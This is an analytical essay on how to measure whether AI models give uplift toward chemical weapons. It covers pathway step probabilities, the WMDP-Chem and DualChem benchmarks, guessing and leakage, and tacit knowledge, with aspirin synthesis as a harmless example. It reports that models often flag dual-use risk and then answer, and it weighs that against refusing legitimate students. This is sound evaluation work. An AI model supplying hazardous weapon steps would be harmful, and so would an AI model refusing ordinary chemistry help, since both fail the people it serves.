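A threshold applied to each score separately can miss a model that helps a little on every step. Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material if any one score rises by at least a tenth of its range, the rise is statistically significant, and it appears both when people plan from scratch and when they revise a plan. In the five-step example, raising every step from 0.5 to 0.59 would more than double the total, from 3.1% to 7%, but no step would rise enough to count. The rise of four percentage points would also be too small to count in the experts' separate estimates for the whole plan. Raising just one step to 0.6 would be enough, even though the total would increase only to 3.8%.

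### Why the product is usually wrong

The numbers above were probabilities, which tests don't produce. A model that answers 80% of purification questions correctly doesn't give a novice an 80% chance of purifying anything. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts to estimate the probability of success at each step from a given benchmark score, with a range around each estimate. A computer then draws thousands of values from the ranges and combines them, which gives a spread of possible overall probabilities. The spread can be very wide. If the probability for each of five steps lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, the overall probability lies between 0.2% and 17%.

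Unmeasured steps further widen the range of possible totals. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) recommend choosing tasks that match the steps of a pathway, so that together they help to estimate the whole, but acknowledge that their three biology tasks leave steps out. If three steps out of five score 0.9 and nobody has measured the other two, the total could be anything from 0 to 73%. The unmeasured steps tend to come late in the pathway. Anterola and colleagues found that most biological tests cover planning and laboratory knowledge, and that none of the indicators they reviewed dealt specifically with delivery.

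Even good estimates for each step can be multiplied only if each one assumes success at the earlier steps. Tests usually measure steps separately, but success at one step is not independent of success at another, because the same general skill helps at several. Someone who is good at purification is probably also good at running the reaction. Suppose there are five steps, and half of all attackers are skilled, with a 90% chance of success at each step, while the other half are unskilled, with a 10% chance. The average at each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives about 3%. But the skilled half complete all five steps 59% of the time and the unskilled half almost never do, so the true figure is about 30%, ten times higher.

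Testers can correct for this by estimating the chances separately for each skill level, as Anterola and colleagues propose for biology. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion to the work by Murray and colleagues, experts instead estimated the chance of success at each step given success at the previous one. But testing the steps separately can also make the pathway look too easy. A test of recrystallisation starts with a reasonable batch of crude aspirin, but a student who overheated the flask earlier may have to start with a worse one.

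People can also retry a failed step, as when the student dissolves poor crystals and starts again. With three independent tries at each step, a 0.5 chance becomes $1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875$, and the five-step total rises from 3% to 51%. That is an upper limit, because someone who has misunderstood the method will fail the same way each time, and people may also run out of material or not notice that a step has failed. A model could help most by helping people notice failures, and a test that marks a single answer would not measure that help.

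Finally, people can buy or borrow help. Almost nobody who wants aspirin makes it. If there are several independent ways to complete a step, the chance that at least one works is

$$p_{\text{step}} = 1 - (1 - r_1)(1 - r_2)\cdots$$

where $r_1$, $r_2$ and so on are the chances for each way. Anterola and colleagues use this formula for acquisition and delivery, and warn that treating either as a single obstacle understates the risk. It also changes what a model is worth. Suppose the student has a 0.5 chance of purifying her product and a friend who would manage it nine times in ten. Between them they already succeed 95% of the time, so a model that raises her own chance to 0.9 adds only four percentage points. An attacker without such a friend would gain 40. Recruiting helpers has its own cost, however, since any of them might go to the police.

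Correlated skill, retries and outside help all make the true chance of success higher than the product of the step probabilities, while accumulated mistakes and the risk of discovery make it lower. There have been too few biological attacks to show which effect is larger. Chemical attacks have a somewhat longer record, but each involved a particular group with particular resources. The chain model is much more useful for finding out which assumption an estimate depends on than for predicting how often attacks would succeed.

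### How fine should a step be?

The calculations assume the pathway has already been divided into steps, but the size of those steps affects what the test measures. For aspirin, a tester could ask about the entire preparation, from choosing a method to checking the product. A narrower question would cover only purification, and an even narrower one would ask how to choose a solvent. The narrowest might ask why most solids dissolve better in hot liquid than in cold, which doesn't mention aspirin and could appear in a school exam.

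The answer key to a question about how to make a dangerous product from start to finish would be a set of instructions. If the model failed, the tester wouldn't know whether it had chosen a poor method or made a mistake in the purification, and if it succeeded, a developer wouldn't know which part to guard. Narrower questions are safer to handle and show more precisely where the model succeeds or fails, but a correct answer to one is weaker evidence of dangerous capability because it may reflect only ordinary chemistry knowledge.

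The framework by Ackerman and colleagues shows how hard this trade-off is to avoid. They told the experts to leave out tasks that would serve many kinds of attack, and later removed questions that were easy to answer without AI or that concerned terrorism in general. Removing these, along with duplicates and unclear questions, cut the set from 2,991 questions to 1,361. The screening separated biological attacks from other attacks, but it separated them from ordinary biology only to the extent that textbook questions are easy to look up. One of their published examples concerns a routine culturing technique that students learn in an introductory practical. The question writers also had to avoid naming a particular agent, which made the questions reusable but removed the clearest sign of a harmful purpose. Ackerman and colleagues accept that the prompts most useful to a low-skilled attacker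 may be identical to those of a harmless beginner.

Gupta and colleagues chose broad steps instead. A whole stage of an attack plan can't be mistaken for coursework, but marking the plans took 46 technical and 32 operational specialists, and the plans are sensitive documents. A hierarchy lets a tester ask narrow questions and report the results by stage, which helps with diagnosis. It doesn't remove the overlap with chemistry teaching, because coursework questions grouped under "production" still test knowledge of coursework.

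### When harmless pieces combine

One objection is that dividing the pathway hides the danger, since an attacker only needs to collect and combine the harmless pieces. Murray and colleagues similarly note that a capability may be of little concern alone but of more concern alongside another. Ackerman and colleagues seem to share this worry. They published the names of their broad categories but restricted the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users because it might serve as a blueprint.

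A model that can plan might choose and order the pieces for an attacker, which makes the usual reply, that combining them is the hard part, much weaker. The reply is a good one when the attacker has only a library to work from. A university library already holds most of the components, and readers seldom assemble them into anything dangerous. To combine them, an attacker has to see, for example, that an early choice will cause trouble three steps later.

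Combining steps therefore needs its own test. Anterola and colleagues describe one from cybersecurity, in which models attack a simulated company network through 32 linked steps and the tester records how far each model gets. Nobody can safely build the equivalent for a chemical weapon, but a tester could use aspirin. Suppose Retort, the invented model that finishes one aspirin run in ten, scores 0.9 on each of five steps when tested on them separately. Multiplying those scores gives a predicted completion rate of 59%. The gap between 59% and the actual 10% is a rough measure of how badly Retort links the steps. If a later version closed the gap, its developer would have reason to worry, even though no single step score had changed. That version would also be more useful to drug companies, whose chemists plan and carry out long preparations as part of their ordinary work.

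## What do written tests of dual-use chemistry measure?

Step scores like Retort's usually come from written questions, which are cheap to run and quick to mark. The best-known public set for chemistry is WMDP-Chem, the chemical part of a benchmark Li and colleagues released in 2024. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, worked with the US government to release a newer set, DualChem, in October 2026. It is hard to say how much of a model's percentage score on either test reflects ordinary chemistry knowledge, even though the score looks like a measure of danger.

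### How experts wrote WMDP-Chem

Li and colleagues started from a possible attack rather than a chemistry syllabus. Academics and technical consultants first described how an attacker might proceed, from obtaining materials to making, purifying, checking, transporting and using the product. They then wrote questions that an attacker might have to answer, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The whole benchmark, including biology and cybersecurity, cost more than $200,000.

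The team sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is general science, which they want models to keep, and the highest is knowledge that would directly help someone build a weapon. The questions come from the middle level. In chemistry the boundaries are hard to draw, because a single topic such as synthesis contains questions that range from harmless to very sensitive. The team removed questions that experts flagged as sensitive, and checked biology and chemistry an extra time because most of the concerns were about those subjects. They favoured knowledge that is useful for attack, and mostly left out protective knowledge such as safety protocols.

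An early version of the benchmark had 4,157 questions, 412 of them on chemistry. The edition Li and colleagues published at a machine learning conference has 3,668, with 408 on chemistry. The table below shows how the early version divides its chemistry questions. The last column gives the 95% margin of error for a model that scores 70% in that category, treating the questions as a random sample of the topic.

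| Category | Questions | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 130 | ±8 |
| Synthesis | 78 | ±10 |
| Deployment mechanisms | 65 | ±11 |
| Miscellaneous | 42 | ±14 |
| Sourcing and procurement | 41 | ±14 |
| Analysis and verification | 21 | ±20 |
| Purification | 20 | ±20 |
| Bypass mechanisms | 15 | ±23 |

The test's writers labelled almost a third of the questions general knowledge, the largest category. Purification, the step that gave the aspirin student trouble, has 20 questions, so a model that scores 80% on it has answered only four more correctly than a model that scores 60%. The full test has a margin of error of about four points and can rank models overall, but it has too few questions on each step of the pathway to show which one a model has made easier.

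About a fifth of the questions concern deployment or bypass mechanisms. Li and colleagues include knowledge of physical properties such as density and solubility, which every chemistry course covers, even in these late stages, where the overlap with teaching should be smallest. Their description of the attacker also includes explosives, so a high score may partly reflect knowledge of explosives rather than chemical weapons.

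Other written knowledge tests also mostly cover prerequisites, partly because those are the questions people are willing to write. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, sorts 3,773 knowledge questions in biology and chemistry into eighteen classes of dual-use capability. Of these, 3,469 (92%) fall into two classes that cover the general science someone needs first, and 1,533 of those are chemistry questions. The framework also has 200 requests for harmful help, which are more often about misuse itself, but only three concern chemical warfare agents and four concern chemical synthesis.

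*SciHazard* (2026) makes a different criticism of WMDP and similar tests, that they measure factual recall when they should present scenarios someone could act on. The criticism is fair, though it also helps promote a rival benchmark. *SciHazard* pairs hazardous substances with stages of misuse and scores how harmful each response is. This is closer to what an attacker would do, but a model can get a low harm score either because it refused or because it didn't know the answer, a problem that multiple choice avoids.

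### Why a score can rise without new threat knowledge

In November 2026, Reflection AI reported WMDP-Chem scores of between 58.6% and 78.2% for the models it evaluated. Even the best model got more than one question in five wrong, so a stronger model could still score higher. The low end of the range is more of a problem. A low score was supposed to be the informative result, but even the weakest model scored more than twice what random guessing would earn, so the test can't rule out any of these models as a concern.

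The percentages also overstate how much the models know. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest with a chance $c$ of being right, its score is

$$S = k + (1-k)\,c \quad\text{so}\quad k = \frac{S-c}{1-c}$$

With four options and blind guessing, $c$ is 0.25, and the reported range of 58.6% to 78.2% becomes 45% to 71%.

Guesses often beat chance because the answer options contain clues. Suppose a question asks why the aspirin student adds water at the end of the reaction. Three options are "to change the colour", "to make it heavier" and "to cool the bench", and the fourth is "to destroy the leftover acetic anhydride before she filters off the product". Someone who has never studied chemistry would pick the fourth, because it is longer and more specific and sounds as if an expert wrote it. Question writers take more care over the right answer than the wrong ones, and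 language models are very good at detecting the difference. If such clues raised $c$ to 0.40, the estimate of the models' knowledge would fall to between 31% and 64%.

A tester can estimate how much the style of the answer options helps a model by giving it the four options without the question. Guessing would score about 25%, so anything above that comes from the options alone. This is an upper limit on the effect of style, because a model may also use real knowledge of chemistry to reject an absurd option.

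Test questions can also leak into training data: WMDP's questions and answers have been on the public web since 2024, so later models may have been trained on them. A model that could answer 60% of the questions without having seen them, and has memorised the answers to a random 30%, will score 72%. Testers can check for leakage by rewording the questions, or writing new ones of the same kind, and seeing whether the score drops. Leakage is harder to prevent. Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions* reported that the ChemBench team took care to choose questions that nobody could easily find online, but this protection ends once a team publishes its own test. Scale kept the DualChem questions private for this reason. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, told FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*,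 that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests.

The last of these problems, saturation, means that a test has stopped distinguishing the models that take it. This can happen well below 100%. In item response theory, a method from educational testing, each question has a difficulty $b$, each test-taker has an ability $\theta$, and in a simple version

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

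Two models with abilities of 3 and 5 would correctly answer an easy question, with a difficulty of 0, 95% and 99% of the time. On a question with a difficulty of 4, they would succeed 27% and 73% of the time. A test made mostly of easy questions will therefore give them nearly the same score, and a few wrong answers in the marking key could hide the remaining difference.

In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory to dual-use biology tests. They found that many tasks no longer gave any information about what newer models could do, though a smaller set still did. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk. An average score can therefore stay stable while models improve on the questions that testers care about.

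The same analysis of WMDP-Chem would show which of its 408 questions still separate good models from very good ones, but not why those questions are hard. A chemistry question may be hard because it depends on a dangerous fact that few people know, or because the answer takes six steps of ordinary reasoning about a large molecule. The equation above includes only one ability, so it does not distinguish these two kinds of difficulty.

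### Is the score about threats or about chemistry?

Discriminant validity is the degree to which a test measures its intended target and not something correlated with it. For dual-use chemistry the obvious correlate is general chemical skill. A simple model of a score makes the problem visible:

$$S = w\,G + (1-w)\,H + \text{error}$$

Suppose a written test's score is a weighted average of general chemical skill and specific hazardous knowledge, each measured out of 100, with 80% of the weight on general skill. A model with 50 in each would score 50. If its general skill rose to 80 and it learned nothing hazardous, its score would rise to 74. If it instead gained 30 points of hazardous knowledge and no general skill, its score would rise only to 56. A developer relying on the score would therefore worry more about the model that had learned nothing hazardous.

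The value of 0.8 is invented, but there are two reasons to expect the real value to be high. A model has to read a structure, understand the chemical names and work out what reacts with what before it can use any specialised fact. The safety review also raises the weight, because the questions that experts removed as too sensitive presumably depended most on $H$.

General skill can account for most of the variance in scores even when the weights are equal, because models may differ more in $G$ than in $H$. If general skill has a standard deviation of 20 points across models, hazardous knowledge has a standard deviation of 5, and the two are independent, then general skill accounts for $400/425$, or 94%, of the variance, ignoring error.

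Models differ a lot in general skill. In OpenAI's results on MedChemBench, its drug research benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 26 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. If that gain carried over directly to $G$ and hazardous knowledge didn't change, scores on a test that gives $G$ a weight of 0.8 would rise by about 21 points. That is slightly more than the gap between the best and worst WMDP-Chem scores in Reflection AI's comparison.

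Li and colleagues' check with 122 private biology questions doesn't settle the matter, even for biology. A good proxy would produce similar scores on the public and private questions, but so would a pair of general biology exams. What a tester needs to know is whether the public test still predicts the private one among models with equal general skill. With enough models, the partial correlation gives an answer:

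$$r_{PQ\cdot G} = \frac{r_{PQ} - r_{PG}\,r_{QG}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{PG}^2)(1-r_{QG}^2)}}$$

where $P$ is the public test, $Q$ the private one and $G$ a test of general skill. Suppose the public and private tests correlate at 0.9. If each also correlates at 0.95 with general skill, the partial correlation is almost exactly zero, and the public test adds nothing to an ordinary exam. If each correlates at 0.8 with general skill, the partial correlation is 0.72, and the public test is picking up something of its own. The same 0.9 is consistent with both cases, and Li and colleagues tested only two models, which is far too few to tell them apart.

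*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, was an early attempt to compare safety tests with general ability. They combined many models' results on ordinary benchmarks into one capability score and found that WMDP scores rose strongly with it. A test of general skill would show this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that WMDP is one. A larger model may pick up both chemistry and hazardous facts because it was trained on more text and retained more of it, just as children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both grow with age.

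Li and colleagues, however, altered models so that their WMDP scores in biology and cybersecurity fell almost to the level of guessing, while their scores on a broad academic test dropped by only a few points. The WMDP scores must depend, then, on something narrower than general ability. That could still be ordinary knowledge of the field, since the altered models also did much worse at introductory virology. The team didn't try chemistry because they were less sure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general capability. They evidently suspected that the chemical questions were harder to separate from ordinary chemistry.

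A more direct approach is to look for hazardous knowledge without asking questions. *Is My Language Model a Biohazard?* compares how familiar twelve open-weight models are with 1,000 toxic compounds and 1,000 non-toxic ones. Its measure is perplexity, which is low when a model finds a piece of text predictable:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to each of the $N$ pieces of a written structure. All twelve models gave the toxic compounds lower perplexity.

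That result may have explanations other than an excess of hazardous knowledge. Toxic compounds appear in safety data sheets, regulations and court cases, so they come up more often in training data. They may also have shorter or simpler structures. The "toxic" group consists of chemicals with the international health hazard symbol, which mostly marks longer-term harms such as cancer and also appears on petrol. The two groups are the same size, but a fair comparison would also match the chemicals for how often people write about them and how complicated their structures are. A model that can write out a structure doesn't necessarily know how to make the molecule.

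Finally, general chemical skill varies by branch, but the equation treats it as one thing. Chemistry World reported that on ChemBench in 2024, models did well on general and technical topics but struggled with safety and analytical chemistry. A dual-use test with many questions about analytical chemistry would then have ranked models partly by their weakness in an ordinary branch of chemistry. The comparison with general skill therefore has to use questions from the same branches as the dual-use test.

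### What DualChem found

Li and colleagues looked for knowledge that was mainly offensive, whereas *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions designed so that they could support either legitimate research or harmful misuse. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. The questions cover topics including molecular design, synthesis procedures, purification, validation and information handling. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave FedScoop the example of a question about how to synthesise a protein, where the same process could produce a good material or a bad one.

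The government took part through the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Specialists from CAISSI and elsewhere in government advised on the scope and question categories. According to Fenkell, the government chose chemistry.

Scale tested more than 30 models. Their average accuracy was about 50%, and the best reached about 67%. These figures are hard to interpret because Sehwag's announcement doesn't give the question format or a score for experts. If each question had four options, an average of 50% would mean that the typical model knew about a third of the answers and guessed the rest. If the questions were open-ended, it would mean that the model produced half of the answers unaided, which is much harder.

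Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% without a model and about 48% with one. Sehwag describes this gain as meaningful, with potential real-world consequences.

The people who had help scored slightly below the average model working alone, and 19 points below the best one. The announcement doesn't say which models they used. If they used one of the best, they failed to get much of the model's knowledge into their answers. They may have asked the wrong questions, or trusted themselves over the model when they shouldn't have. In that case, people would gain more by learning to use the models better. If they used a weaker model, they may have already gotten nearly all the help it could provide, and people would gain more by waiting for better models.

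The announcement also omits the number of participants, how long they had, whether the same people took the test both times, and, most importantly, what the unaided group could consult. FedScoop explains uplift as help beyond what a person already knows, which is an easier standard to meet than help beyond other available tools. Someone with a search engine would probably also have beaten 32%. Scale's researchers had used a stricter design in biology, where *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use In Silico Biology Tasks* compares novices who had a language model with novices who had only the internet.

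The precision of the 16-point gain depends on the number of participants. Suppose there were 20 people in each group and individual scores had a standard deviation of 12 points. The standard error of the difference would be $12\sqrt{2/20} \approx 3.8$ points, so the true gain would probably lie between 8 and 24. We could conclude that the model helped, but the range would be too wide to compare one model with another.

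### Recognising a risk and answering anyway

DualChem also tested the models' judgement. Models often flagged a question as potentially dual-use and then gave a substantive answer, and how often a model flagged a risk was only weakly related to how often it refused. Models were also given examples that experts had labelled as benign or harmful and asked to rate how serious a question's dual-use risk was. Their ratings agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings.

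Sehwag told FedScoop that she was most surprised by the gap between noticing risk and refusing to answer. She had expected models to refuse questions with high risk and little benefit, and to answer those with low risk and high benefit, but their responses followed neither pattern.

A model that answers every question on the test might be careless, or it might have sensibly judged that none was bad enough to refuse. The questions are ambiguous by design. A chemistry lecturer who hears one will often notice the possible misuse and answer anyway, because nearly everyone who asks has a good reason. It is correct to recognise that a purification question could help someone make a weapon, but refusing to answer it would also turn away a student trying to purify off-white aspirin.

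Sehwag's observation about risk and benefit is better evidence of poor judgement, since a model that was weighing the two should at least answer less often as the balance gets worse. But the way Scale chose the questions makes any such pattern hard to see. If nobody includes clearly harmless or clearly harmful questions, the risks in the set will all be fairly similar, and correlations shrink when the range is narrow. For a full-range correlation $r$ and a sample with a fraction $u$ of the full spread, the expected correlation is

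$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.8 between risk and refusals would appear as 0.41 in a set of questions with a third of the normal spread of risk. A tester could easily check for this effect by adding some obviously innocent and some obviously alarming questions and seeing whether refusals then follow the risk.

The result on severity has a similar weakness. Weak agreement with experts counts against a model only if the experts agree with each other, and they may not on deliberately ambiguous questions. If the experts' average ratings had a reliability of 0.5 (roughly, the correlation between the averages of two such panels), even a model with perfect judgement could correlate with them at only about $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. The announcement gives no figure for the experts' agreement. Disagreement among chemists about which questions are dangerous would itself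 be an important finding, because it would mean there is no settled judgement for a model to learn.

### The comparison that would isolate threat knowledge

To find out whether DualChem's 16 points have anything to do with threats, a tester would need a second set of questions. A matched ordinary question is as hard as a dual-use one, and needs the same kind of skill, but has no plausible harmful use. The same people would answer both sets, with and without a model. Three invented results for the ordinary questions show how much depends on the comparison:

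| Questions | Without a model | With a model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualChem, as reported | 32% | 48% | 16 points |
| Matched ordinary questions, case A | 32% | 48% | 16 points |
| Matched ordinary questions, case B | 32% | 36% | 4 points |
| Matched ordinary questions, case C | 32% | 56% | 24 points |

In case A, the model made people better at chemistry, and the gain isn't evidence of any help specific to threats. In case B, 12 of the 16 points are specific to the dual-use questions, and a developer should find out what the model supplied. In case C, the model helped less with dual-use questions than with ordinary ones. Its safeguards might be working, or it might know less about those topics.

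Neither Sehwag's announcement nor FedScoop's report mentions such a control. Without one, the human result fits all three cases. Case A seems the most likely starting assumption, because a question that could equally come from a legitimate researcher is close to an ordinary chemistry question.

Matched questions are hard to write. Suppose aspirin were the dangerous product. A dual-use question might ask why a batch loses purity when it stays too long in hot water, and the matched question could ask the same about a perfume ingredient that water breaks down in the same way. Anyone who understands the reaction will get both right, which would show the tester that the first question didn't depend on knowledge of aspirin. A question about some peculiarity of aspirin that chemists don't meet elsewhere would depend on that knowledge.

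This suggests a way to check the questions before testing any model. Chemists with good general training but no experience in chemical defence should find the dual-use and ordinary questions equally hard. Specialists from defence laboratories should do better than them only on the dual-use questions. If the specialists have no advantage on a question, it measures general skill, even if it looks alarming, and testers should leave it out of any score for threat knowledge. However, there are few such specialists, and the questions that pass this check would probably be ones that nobody wants to publish.

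The starting scores have to match too. A model that closes 24% of the gap to full marks raises a score of 32% to 48%, but a score of 80% only to 85%. If the ordinary questions were easier, the smaller gain on them would look like evidence of a threat-specific effect, even though the model had helped equally with both sets. The two sets also have to be equally unfamiliar. If the dual-use questions were old and public while the ordinary ones were new and private, leakage would look like hazardous knowledge.

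Comparing two gains also takes more people than measuring one. In the earlier example, with 20 people per group, the margin of error on a single gain was about 8 points. If the errors in the two gains were independent, the margin on their difference would be about 11 points, so even the 12-point difference in case B would be barely distinguishable from chance. Having the same people answer both sets reduces this margin, because someone who is good at chemistry will do well on both, and subtracting one result from the other cancels that out.

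The idea has support among people who work on detecting chemical weapons. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a newsletter essay on open-source intelligence, calls for tests in which a model examines fragments of evidence, such as a procurement chain or an image of a factory, and must distinguish suspicious cases from matched dual-use controls. The tests would use documented public cases, so they could avoid dangerous new questions. They would measure a model's usefulness to investigators rather than to attackers, but the controls would serve the same purpose. Without them, a model could identify every weapons plant by calling all chemical factories suspicious, which would not help anyone.

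### What if general skill is the hazard?

Someone could object that subtracting general chemistry removes the very thing to worry about. An attacker who can't purify a solid, or tell that a reaction has failed, needs the same help as a student making aspirin. If a model makes people better at all chemistry, it makes them better at harmful chemistry too, and the danger is no smaller if the attacker improves just as much on matched ordinary questions.

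This objection is valid but limited. A result like case A would show where the help comes from, but not that a model is safe. The objection is strongest for beginners, who lack the basics. DualChem's participants already had chemistry degrees and still scored only 32% unaided, so they lacked either more advanced general chemistry or specialised knowledge. Those two explanations call for different responses, and only the matched questions could separate them.

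If the objection is right and general skill is the hazard, testers also don't need secret questions, export lawyers or a panel of weapons specialists. An ordinary chemistry exam that anyone could publish would measure the danger just as well. MedChemBench would be a weapons test, and every improvement that OpenAI reported for drug research would count as an increase in risk. That may be true, but developers can't use a measure that rises with every useful model to decide which models need unusual precautions.

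The source of the gain also determines what a developer can do about it. If a model helps through a limited set of specialised facts, the developer can try to withhold those facts without affecting the model's other chemistry knowledge. If it helps through general competence, the developer would have to make the model worse at chemistry for everyone or rely on barriers outside the model, such as controls on materials.

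Specialised knowledge can still matter when general skill is high. Suppose two models both have a general skill of 80 out of 100, but one has 20 for hazardous knowledge and the other has 60. With the earlier weight of 0.8 on general skill, they would score 68 and 76, and a reader would conclude that both are good at chemistry and the second is slightly better. On questions that passed the specialists' check, the second model would score far higher, and it is the model that could tell a competent chemist with bad intentions something they don't already know.

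## Can a test capture knowledge that is not written down?

A written test needs an answer key, so it can only measure knowledge that an expert can express in words, as a number or as a choice between options. The aspirin student also depends on tacit knowledge. Her instructor can see at a glance that a flask is cooling too fast, yet have trouble explaining how. If an attacker needs a lot of knowledge like that, a model could pass every written exam and still be of little use to them.

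### What chemists know and don't write

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, who was a physical chemist before he became a philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he argued that people know more than they can tell, and gave the example of recognising a face. An earlier example of his was cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and for a lean of angle $\theta$ at speed $v$ the turn needs a radius of

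$$r = \frac{v^2}{g\tan\theta}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Hardly any cyclists know this formula, and learning it wouldn't keep a beginner upright.

People now use the term more loosely. *The Making of a Biosafety Officer*, in Issues in Science and Technology, applies it to working knowledge gained over nearly three decades, some of it learned systematically and some picked up as situations arose. Much of that knowledge could presumably be written in a manual.

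Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Relational tacit knowledge could be written down but isn't. Somatic tacit knowledge has to be learned by the body. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and a person acquires it by taking part in it. Balancing a bicycle is somatic, but riding one through city traffic is partly collective, because it depends on local habits about who gives way.

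| Collins's term | Example from the aspirin laboratory | What a text model could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | Scratching the inside of the flask often starts crystals forming when none appear | Most of it, if someone has mentioned it in the training data or the model can work it out |
| Somatic | Pouring a hot solution through filter paper before it crystallises in the funnel | A description and a list of common mistakes, but not the practice |
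| Collective | Knowing what this laboratory accepts as clean, and whose readings to trust | General customs that people write about, but not a place in a particular group |

Collins studied relational tacit knowledge in the 1970s, when British laboratories were trying to build a new type of laser. He found no laboratory that had succeeded from published papers alone. Every successful group had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. In one case the length of some electrical leads was critical, but the papers didn't mention it because the researchers who wrote them didn't know it mattered.

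A language model could help a lot with relational knowledge. It could learn the trick with the flask if just one student posted it online. It can also prompt users to describe what they have done so far, which a manual can't. This helps when experts have left things out, which they often do only because they don't know what the reader is missing. But a model could not have learned about the leads from anything written before someone noticed them.

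The limits on somatic and collective knowledge are less fixed than they look. Collins treated somatic knowledge as a limitation of human bodies, since an engineer can build the cycling formula into a machine that balances. Laboratory robots could likewise do the pouring. He also argued that machines could not acquire collective knowledge without taking part in social life. That is harder to defend now that language models handle ordinary conversation so well, at least for customs that show up in text.

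### What weapons programmes struggled with

The case that tacit knowledge limits weapons programmes began with nuclear weapons. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American bomb designers for a 1995 paper and concluded that design depended on judgement, which new designers learned from experienced ones. If a whole generation stopped designing and testing, they argued, the world might partly "uninvent" the bomb. They also noted that the Soviet Union and Britain needed years to build their own bombs, even though Soviet designers had detailed information from spies and British scientists had worked on the American project. Producing the plutonium took much of that time, however, which weakens this evidence.

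Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar argument about biological weapons. Vogel found that a well-known virus experiment in an American university laboratory relied on preparations that experienced staff had learned from one another and that still varied from batch to batch. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described a Soviet production site that received written methods from an older one but still needed specialists to move there and several years of adjustment. She put much of the blame on management, because secrecy kept people from talking to colleagues who could have helped and political pressure discouraged them from reporting failures. A chatbot can't fix either problem, although a small group that consults one may need colleagues less.

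Richard Danzig and colleagues studied the case closest to chemistry, Aum Shinrikyo, partly by interviewing imprisoned members. The group had money, buildings and years to work, but its biological programme failed. Its chemical programme, led by a man with postgraduate training in organic chemistry, produced nerve agent on a small scale. A plant meant to produce far more never ran as planned, and members repeatedly injured themselves. Danzig and colleagues also found that the group's strict hierarchy helped it start ambitious projects but made it hard to assess them honestly.

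The Aum case only partly supports the tacit-knowledge argument. A trained chemist made considerable progress, and the worst difficulties were with scale and organisation. Danzig and colleagues concluded that chemical weapons were probably more accessible than biological ones to a group like Aum. The historical argument therefore rests mostly on nuclear and biological programmes, and it applies less strongly to chemical weapons, which Aum used to kill people in Tokyo.

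### Do language models remove the barrier?

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued in a 2025 paper for RAND, an American policy research organisation, that safety assessments overestimate tacit knowledge as a barrier to misuse. Their main historical example was the Norwegian extremist who built a large bomb in 2011, alone and without chemical training, from written sources. They also identified the elements needed for success in a virology laboratory task and argued that each could be described in words. They reported that three models from 2024 accurately guided a user through those elements.

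This is good evidence that the crucial knowledge can be put into words, but much weaker evidence that a beginner could act on them. Brent and McKelvey judged what the models wrote, and nobody carried out the instructions. The Norwegian case shows that one determined person managed a difficult technical project, but not how many others, if any, tried and gave up.

Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, defends the older view that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship, muscle memory and memory of how things look and feel, and that reading the entire internet can't replace these. The two sides are partly discussing different things, since Brent and McKelvey's argument works well for relational knowledge and Olvera's for somatic knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) asks whether AI lowers the tacit barrier itself or only helps with knowledge that was already explicit, and the answer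 would settle the matter.

Tacit knowledge had also started to become less of a barrier before language models existed. Revill and Jefferson argued that information and communications technology had already eroded some aspects of it. For example, a student can learn things from a video of someone filtering a hot solution that she couldn't learn from a printed manual, though she may still spill the solution on her first attempt.

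The best evidence so far comes from a laboratory trial in biology in which few novices succeeded, with or without a model. Poor hands-on skill seems to explain fewer of the failures than the results first suggested. Of the participants who had a model, 56 appeared to have chosen the right materials for one task, but only 12 (21%) completed it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part was up to 41%. The models had often given wrong advice, of a kind that Rodriguez and colleagues say 2026 models no longer give.

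This partly supports both sides. Better advice would have prevented many of the failures, as Brent and McKelvey would expect. But 17 of the 29 people in a position to succeed still failed, and a lack of somatic knowledge may explain why. The task also involved living material, which tends to behave less predictably than most chemicals, so correct written advice might get a novice further in chemistry.

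AI developers already treat help with troubleshooting as a risk. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that leading AI companies set up. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) lists troubleshooting among the ways models may reduce the expertise that advanced biology requires.

### How diagnosis differs from recall

Troubleshooting is the obvious place to look for unwritten knowledge, because manuals mostly describe what happens when a procedure works. For example, the aspirin student dries her product and measures its melting point. It starts to soften at 118 °C and has melted completely by 127 °C, well below the 135 °C melting point of pure aspirin.

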